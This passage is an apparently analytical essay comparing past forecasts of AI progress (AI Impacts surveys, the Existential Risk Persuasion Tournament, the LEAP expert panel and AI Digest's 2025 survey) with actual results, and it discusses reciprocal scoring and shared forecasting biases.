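| Routinely produce theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 5% | 2026 |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem (2023 survey) | 2050 | Not asked | 2026 |
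| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 55% | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat the fastest humans in a 5 km street race with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | 2026 |
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2020 | 90% | Not by February 2023 |

Levermore had judged that machines could not yet write the history essay. Two weeks after he published his scores, OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for high-school students that includes essays. The respondents who had given years were therefore almost exactly right, while the forecasts of those who had given probabilities reached a 50% chance only in 2036, 13 years too late.

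The Putnam competition is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025, DeepSeek's model DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, 26 years earlier than the 2016 forecast. The best human entrant had scored 90 on the same problems.

The date for publishable theorems requires more judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem in the theory of computation, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). But the survey's definition also requires a machine to think of the theorems it proves, and to do this routinely. If that takes another ten years, the 2016 forecast will still have been 30 years too late. AI completed the task that sounds harder, solving a long-unsolved problem, when it proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Three years earlier, researchers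 had given that task a 50% chance of being done within 27 years.

Robots met the race milestone on time. In April 2026 a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record and an average of just under 12 minutes per 5 km. Forecasts for the other two physical or game-playing tasks in the table were too early. Robots that folded clothes in public demonstrations in 2024 and 2025 were still slow, so the laundry forecast was probably off by several years.

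These eight tasks are a biased sample of the 32 because they include the ones with the most distant forecasts. Before 2066, a forecast for that year can be shown to be too late but not too early. The older predictions of human-level AI had the reverse problem, since only forecasts that were too early could be proved wrong. Scoring all 32 tasks at the ten-year mark would give better evidence than any selection.

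The three mathematical tasks also count as little more than one task, because machines achieved all of them through the same advance, language models that can reason through long problems. The error seems to be more than a single accident, because it persisted despite new evidence. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical wait for HLMI fell by 12 years but the wait for publishable theorems did not change, although the confidence interval of seven years on either side leaves room for a moderate shift. In 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, researchers still thought machines would not have an even chance of producing such theorems until 2045, 22 years later.

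Researchers in these surveys thus shared a strong bias towards late dates in mathematics and a milder one in language and code, while they expected progress in games and some robotics too soon. How this affects HLMI depends on which tasks machines master last. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including installing the wiring in a new house, which respondents in 2023 put 17 years away. Early success in mathematics need not bring HLMI much closer if physical work is the bottleneck, but it could bring HLMI a great deal closer if machines that can do research also speed up robotics. In 2023 respondents considered the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

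## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys worked alone, without any reward for accuracy. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) rewarded accuracy, gave participants months to think, and had experts debate superforecasters, whose skill is in forecasting rather than AI. If haste or the outlook of a single profession had caused the errors in the surveys, the tournament should have reduced them.

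### The four stages

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Eighty were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or long-term risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The institute counts 172 questions, apparently because many of the 59 asked about several dates. The forecasting had four stages:

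1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Participants joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate.
4. Everyone submitted final individual forecasts, which closed on 31 October.

Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

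Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. So if both groups made the same error, it probably did not come from deferring to each other during the tournament.

### Reciprocal scoring

Organisers can reward accuracy only if they learn the outcome in time, so for dates after 2030 the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two panels and asking each person to predict the other panel's median. Forecasters win larger prizes the smaller the squared distance between their prediction and that median.

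Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another panel's answer rewards honest work if everyone expects the other panel to look for the truth, because the best guess at the panel's answer is then the best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

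Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with one another can also settle on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They can say 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these figures is stable, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. If one person always does the modelling, and the other two know this and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, only 500 million remains stable.

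Their mathematical model gives each forecaster two motives, being right and matching the others. Let x be a forecaster's own best estimate, m the average that she expects from the others, α the strength of her wish to be right and π the strength of the prize. Her best answer is then

f = (αx + πm) / (α + π)

Suppose she thinks an event has a 40% chance but expects the others to say 10%. If the two motives are equally strong, she will say 25%. If she cares only about the prize, she will say 10%, and the organisers will not learn that she disagreed.

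This problem doesn't arise in the model, which assumes that everyone's information is independent and correct on average. Each forecaster then expects the others' average to equal her own best estimate, so x and m are the same. But people who forecast AI have often read the same published estimates. Suppose everyone has seen one such figure and also has private evidence that is equally reliable. A forecaster who only wants to be right gives the two equal weight, but one who also wants to match the others leans towards the published figure, because they have seen it and haven't seen her private evidence. When the two motives are equally strong, her private evidence gets a weight of one third, and when only the prize matters, it gets none. Any error in the published figure then has a larger effect on everyone's forecast, while the private evidence that might have offset it gets less weight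 or none.

Karger and colleagues recognise that people might hold back private information or copy a bias they expect in others. They recommend recruiting people with strong records and putting them in large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Large teams are therefore useful for finding obscure facts, although the person who finds one must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. These measures do not correct an assumption that nearly everyone on both teams already holds.

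They also tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. One competed for prizes based on accuracy, one competed for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and one entered a lottery. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The panel group was therefore about as accurate as the accuracy group, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used participants' full range of forecasts.

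The superforecasters scored −0.87, so the people trying to match them had a good target. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work hard when the target panel is accurate, but it can't show what happens when the panel's members share a large error. Forecasters predicting outcomes in 2100 might share such an error, and nobody would find out for decades.

In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's, which weakened the incentive to distort their own answers. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, than the experts did. The two groups predicted the experts' views about equally well, but the superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters'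 views. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity with their colleagues' opinions rather than greater accuracy about the world.

Reciprocal scoring did not apply to any of the questions that have resolved so far, so it cannot explain the errors in them.

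### Forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. A fourth concerned the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

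| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. All are below 50%, so the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts were both lower than the scores AI systems achieved, despite the groups' different training. Any weighted average of the two medians would also have been too low.

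The superforecasters missed by more than the AI experts on all four questions. On QuALITY, the result was only a little above the experts' median, which was a good forecast by any ordinary standard. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about AI, and adding them to a panel of AI experts would have made these forecasts worse.

The experts' figures may come from very few people. Between five and nine AI experts answered the tournament's questions about when general AI would arrive, compared with about thirty superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two experts could have changed the percentages noticeably.

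### Forecasts of climate technology

Participants instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

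Again the two groups erred on the same side, so averaging their hydrogen forecasts would have reduced the squared error by only 2%.

The participants expected too little progress in AI and too much in hydrogen and carbon capture, which is evidence against a general tendency to expect new technology too late. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in all these cases, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts in the two fields were mostly different people, so this pattern is not one group's habit. Specialists may tend to expect faster progress because they are enthusiastic about their own field or follow its recent advances closely, but a handful of questions is too few to establish a shared cause.

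Moving every technology forecast in the tournament towards faster progress would have improved the forecasts for AI but worsened those for climate technology.

### Comparison with the public and with simple rules

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not hold overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. Accuracy had almost no relation to participants' estimates of long-term risk.

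The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts more of the same does well on such questions.

The no-change rule must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, though. It would have predicted that scores would stay at their 2022 levels, and the actual scores exceeded even the forecasts of people who expected improvement. The rule's good overall result is therefore no reason to expect AI to stop improving. A participant's good overall result is also a poor guide to how well that participant forecasts AI, because most of the score came from questions on other subjects.

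Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 84th percentile. The median did not beat the extended trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. It was still too low on the AI benchmarks and too optimistic about hydrogen, because most participants made the same errors.

### How much the AI results can prove

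The experts' forecasts for MATH and MMLU could have been reasonable, since an outcome with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Evidence of error has to come from several results taken together.

If the three benchmark scores had been unrelated, the experts' forecasts would have implied a 2.3% chance (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) of all three being as high as they were, and the superforecasters' forecasts a 0.13% chance. But the scores were closely related, because the same large language models were tested on all three benchmarks, and a better model usually scores higher on all of them. If the scores had been perfectly correlated, the chance would have equaled the smallest of the three probabilities, which is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters. The right figure for each group lies between these two values, probably nearer the higher one. The benchmarks alone are therefore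 weak evidence against the experts and suggestive evidence against the superforecasters.

The Olympiad forecast looks like a worse error. The superforecasters gave the outcome a 2.3% chance, or about 1 in 43, and the experts gave it 8.6%, or about 1 in 12. But the date depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that experimental models from Google and OpenAI both solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the 2025 set had included a second problem that hard, both models would probably have missed gold, and the forecasts would have looked better even though the technology was the same.

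The Olympiad result is not independent of the others either. The Olympiad tests mathematics, as MATH does, and the result depended on the same family of models. It strengthens the case that forecasters were wrong about language models between 2022 and 2025, but is little evidence about other kinds of AI.

An earlier contest makes it less likely that the forecasters' errors were pure chance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters in mid-2021 to predict benchmark scores for the following year. They expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

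The XPT began in the month when the first of these forecasts failed, so its participants had a chance to learn from the error. The three episodes overlap in subject and time, so they are far from independent tests. But a surprise that nobody could have foreseen in 2021 was public knowledge a year later, and forecasts made after it were still too low. This pattern suggests a directional bias more strongly than a single error would.

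Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 suggest that the error was avoidable. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and too low for MMLU. He may have been lucky, since there were only two results.

### What the two groups had in common

Many participants knew AI had been advancing faster than people expected, and their teams' written arguments show this. Hadshar quotes several of these arguments in a companion analysis of the tournament's forecasts of when general AI would arrive. One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Others answered that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and that many had failed. The early forecasts by Simon and others were thus still affecting forecasts in 2022, now as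 a reason for caution.

Teams also cited the same outside estimates, including the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the forecasting website Metaculus and the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. But this shared reading probably doesn't explain why the superforecasters expected advanced AI so late, because deferring to Metaculus and Cotra would have given earlier dates. Their estimates were around 2040, under somewhat different definitions, while the superforecasters' median for a system meeting the tournament's definition was 2060.

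A more likely cause is that both groups expected the inputs to AI to grow slowly. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, compares their forecasts of spending on the largest training runs with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. In these runs, developers use large amounts of computing power to build a model.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
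|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |

Over six years, spending would grow by a factor of 1.9 at the top of the superforecasters' range, 2.9 at the top of the experts' range, and 5.8 at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's range extrapolates a past trend, so it does not prove the participants wrong, but it shows that both groups expected growth in spending to slow sharply. Anyone who expected that slowdown, whatever their profession, would also tend to expect slower gains on benchmarks.

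The participants gave their final forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but their growth forecasts were already far below the existing trend.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The question behind the superforecasters' date of 2060 has no fixed deadline. It concerns when a single system will be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' 90% range for that system began in 2035 and the experts' in 2029, so an arrival before 2029 would be earlier than both ranges.

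## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of 2025 and 2026

Very few AI experts answered some of the XPT's questions, so the median answers to those questions could have depended on one or two people. The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is much larger. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with a new survey about once a month. The same people answer each time, so the institute can see whether individuals change their minds.

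### How the institute chose the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or waves. The 339 experts who answered at least one wave included 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part.

The organisers wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, leading economists, contributors to the most advanced AI models, employees of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at institutions that work on AI policy. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and let invitees recommend others.

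Of the about 4,000 people on the organisers' own lists, 280 (7%) took part. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a 15% response rate, so non-response bias is a greater concern here. Of those who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory. Among the people invited, the shares were 14% and 18%. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changed the results. Weighting cannot correct for views that nobody recorded, such as those of an economist who ignores the invitation because AI seems overhyped.

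LEAP improves on earlier surveys in other ways. Its questions have written resolution rules. Part of the experts' pay depends on accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, so haste is a less likely cause of any error.

The four professions gave very similar forecasts. In 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. Experts within each profession disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's stated uncertainty. Neither half measures the error that all the experts share. The organisers give the four professions equal weight, but this can do little to reduce a shared error when the professions' medians are nearly the same.

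### Two forecasts about software

In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The best score cannot fall, so the 2026 forecast was too low by at least 19 percentage points.

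The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had expected about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in 20. With ten such models tested independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%. The forecasters should have allowed for this, since the question was about the best score, but the result is only moderate evidence that they underestimated what AI can do.

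The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks and works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

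On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected the record to rise by 1.9 hours over more than eight months, and 1.6 hours of that rise came within 18 days. The new record already exceeded the public's median forecast. By the end of December, a further rise of 18 minutes would take it past the experts' median, and a rise of 24 minutes would take it past the superforecasters'.

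The panel also forecast when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the record would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. For it to take until 2030, from the start of 2027 the doubling time would have to lengthen to about three years. The experts therefore expected a sharp slowdown, as the XPT's participants had expected for spending on AI training.

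### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven unsolved questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In LEAP's second wave, in August and September 2025, panelists answered the question "Will AI solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics" for three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median answers. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one solution if solutions arrive at random, once every 25 years on average.

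| By the end of | Median expert | One solution every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

For the first two dates, the experts' forecasts nearly match the rate at which mathematicians had solved these problems without AI. Many panelists with low forecasts mentioned that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Superforecasters and the public gave similar probabilities.

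AI systems solved two of the problems within 15 months. OpenAI announced the first solution on 8 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Directed by the company's mathematicians, 10,000 AI agents showed that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Scientific American notes that this solves the problem as written but relies on an added force, which some mathematicians may regard as a loophole.

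On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result. The same day Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

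The LEAP question may still resolve as "no" for 2027. For AI assistance to count as "substantial", most of a panel of five mathematicians would have to agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. They seem likely to agree on this for the Riemann proof, since Alpöge writes that he chose the initial approach but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The question also requires the Clay Institute to credibly report that a solution exists. This condition is harder to meet because panelists could read it as requiring the institute to accept the solution under its prize rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

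Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, read the question that way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) responded to Alpöge's announcement on 4 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute will not award the prize until mathematicians understand and broadly accept the proof.

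Two years from the announcement is November 2028. If LEAP's organisers wait for the prize conditions to be met, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and the experts' median forecast of 10% will have a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01. If they accept an earlier acknowledgement from the Clay Institute, the same forecast will score 0.81. A "no" would give good scores both to panelists who had read the prize rules and to those who simply thought that AI could not do the mathematics.

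The forecasts for later dates are a better guide to what the panel thought about AI, because a short wait between publication and award affects them less. A straight line between the medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in mid-2038. Subtracting the minimum wait of two years gives an expected date for the mathematics itself of around mid-2036. Subtracting seven years, roughly the wait for the Poincaré conjecture, gives around mid-2031. On either assumption, the experts' median date was more than four years late. Still, this is one advance in one field, and at least a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

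The panelists' written reasons show how a few public remarks influenced many forecasts. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The first AI solution came from a different company, about two months after that period ended. One panelist with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Others argued that language models could apply known techniques but not invent the concepts such a proof would need.

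Forecasters outside the panel also expected a long wait. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. Their question was stricter than the panel's, since it required the AI system to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Which way the groups erred

On the Millennium question, experts, superforecasters and the public all gave low probabilities to something that AI then did, whether or not it eventually qualifies under the prize rules. No weighted average of their forecasts would have been much more accurate. The three groups' median time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 were also close together, all between 3 and 3.5 hours.

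The public usually expects slower progress than the experts do. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median expert expected 75%. The superforecasters have moved closer to the experts. In 2022 they expected AI to advance more slowly than the experts did, but in spring 2026 they gave an earlier date than the experts for the eight-hour time horizon. Adding them to the panel is therefore less likely to produce forecasts on both sides of the true answer than their different background might suggest.

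The early results all suggest that the panel expected slower progress than occurred, but before a deadline arrives, only forecasts that were too low can be proven wrong. Forecasts on several questions with a deadline at the end of 2026 could turn out too high or too low, including those on the total capacity of large data centres and the share of junior workers among new hires at big technology companies.

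Self-driving cars are the clearest case in which the panel may have expected change too soon. They provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and the median expert predicted 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland predicted 2.2%, assuming that the share would only double each year. He thought that regulators and manufacturers would hold the technology back even if the cars improved quickly. If he is right, the same experts will have underestimated what AI can do in software and mathematics and overestimated how fast people adopt it.

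### Revised estimates of AI's impact

In the first wave in mid-2025, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The institute asked the question again nine months later. The table gives the average expected level among people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

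| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because these are the same people, a change in the sample cannot explain the increase. But large changes went in both directions, with 15% of people raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one. If those percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people made large increases and 29 made large decreases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages also reflect many smaller changes, so they are better evidence of a real shift.

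Most of the shift was towards the middle of the scale. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Experts gave level 9 or above an average chance of 32% in the first wave and 35% in the eighth, though not exactly the same people answered each time. Because LEAP repeats its questions, it could reveal a predictable series of upward revisions, which would suggest bias in a way that a single revision does not.

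### A vote share reported as a probability

The first wave also included three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The launch report stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance. Panelists had instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

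A predicted vote share is not a probability, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. That expert would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance.

More generally, let p be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share who would choose it if it is not. The expected share is then

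pa + (1 − p)b

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so an expert who wants the best score should report this expected share. An answer of 23% can then correspond to very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing it otherwise (b) | Implied probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

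The published figure equals the expert's probability in the first row, where the panel always judges correctly and unanimously. Some panelists probably also misread the question. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered with his own probability, so the average may mix two kinds of answer.

Readers of the launch report pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the question itself, arguing that nobody can settle objectively which of three broad scenarios has come true, but the organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions of them. They also noted that the report's main findings rest on many other questions.

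A separate criticism was that panelists had no option below the slow scenario, even though that scenario has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. If panelists who expected less progress voted for "slow", their votes would be hard to tell apart from those of people who expected what it described.

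A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), avoided the confusion between votes and probabilities by asking people directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. LEAP's experts had predicted a 28% vote share for slow progress. Different people answered the two surveys several months apart, so the difference in wording may not have caused the gap.

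### The date for general AI

LEAP's AGI forecast also depends on a future vote, but here the panelists did estimate a probability. In the eighth wave, they gave the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

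The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is therefore conditional on AGI arriving this century. Treating the two medians as one person's forecast gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by around 2057. The 2057 date is ten years later than the 2023 AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical tasks and so should be harder. The two surveys drew on different experts, and LEAP's date includes any delay before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. Neither difference makes it likely that physical work will be automated first, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably wrong by years. The LEAP panelists gave their dates before AI had solved either of the Millennium Prize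 Problems.

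## AI forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Forecasters in the XPT and LEAP mostly underestimated language models. But some AI forecasts from the same years were accurate or too fast, so adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would have made those worse.

### Forecasts for 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people replied. Most heard of the survey through the organisers' Twitter accounts, mailing list and personal networks.

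Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers. About three quarters of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. The survey's definition covered only cognitive tasks, which makes an early date more plausible. But LEAP's question about general AI also covered mainly non-physical work, and its median expert said 2050. AI Digest had therefore attracted people who expected unusually fast progress.

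| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a strong engineer's solution scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
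| Cybench: hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Revenue here is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

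The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of when people answered. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard had answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The combined median was nearly perfect because the two groups erred in opposite directions, which is called bracketing. Their errors differed because they had seen different evidence, although the organisers had recruited everyone in the same way.

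### Outdated starting figures

Some of the other errors came from the figures that respondents started from. The survey gave the best Cybench score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, which Binksmith and colleagues did not know at the time. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Starting from 45%, the same rise would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

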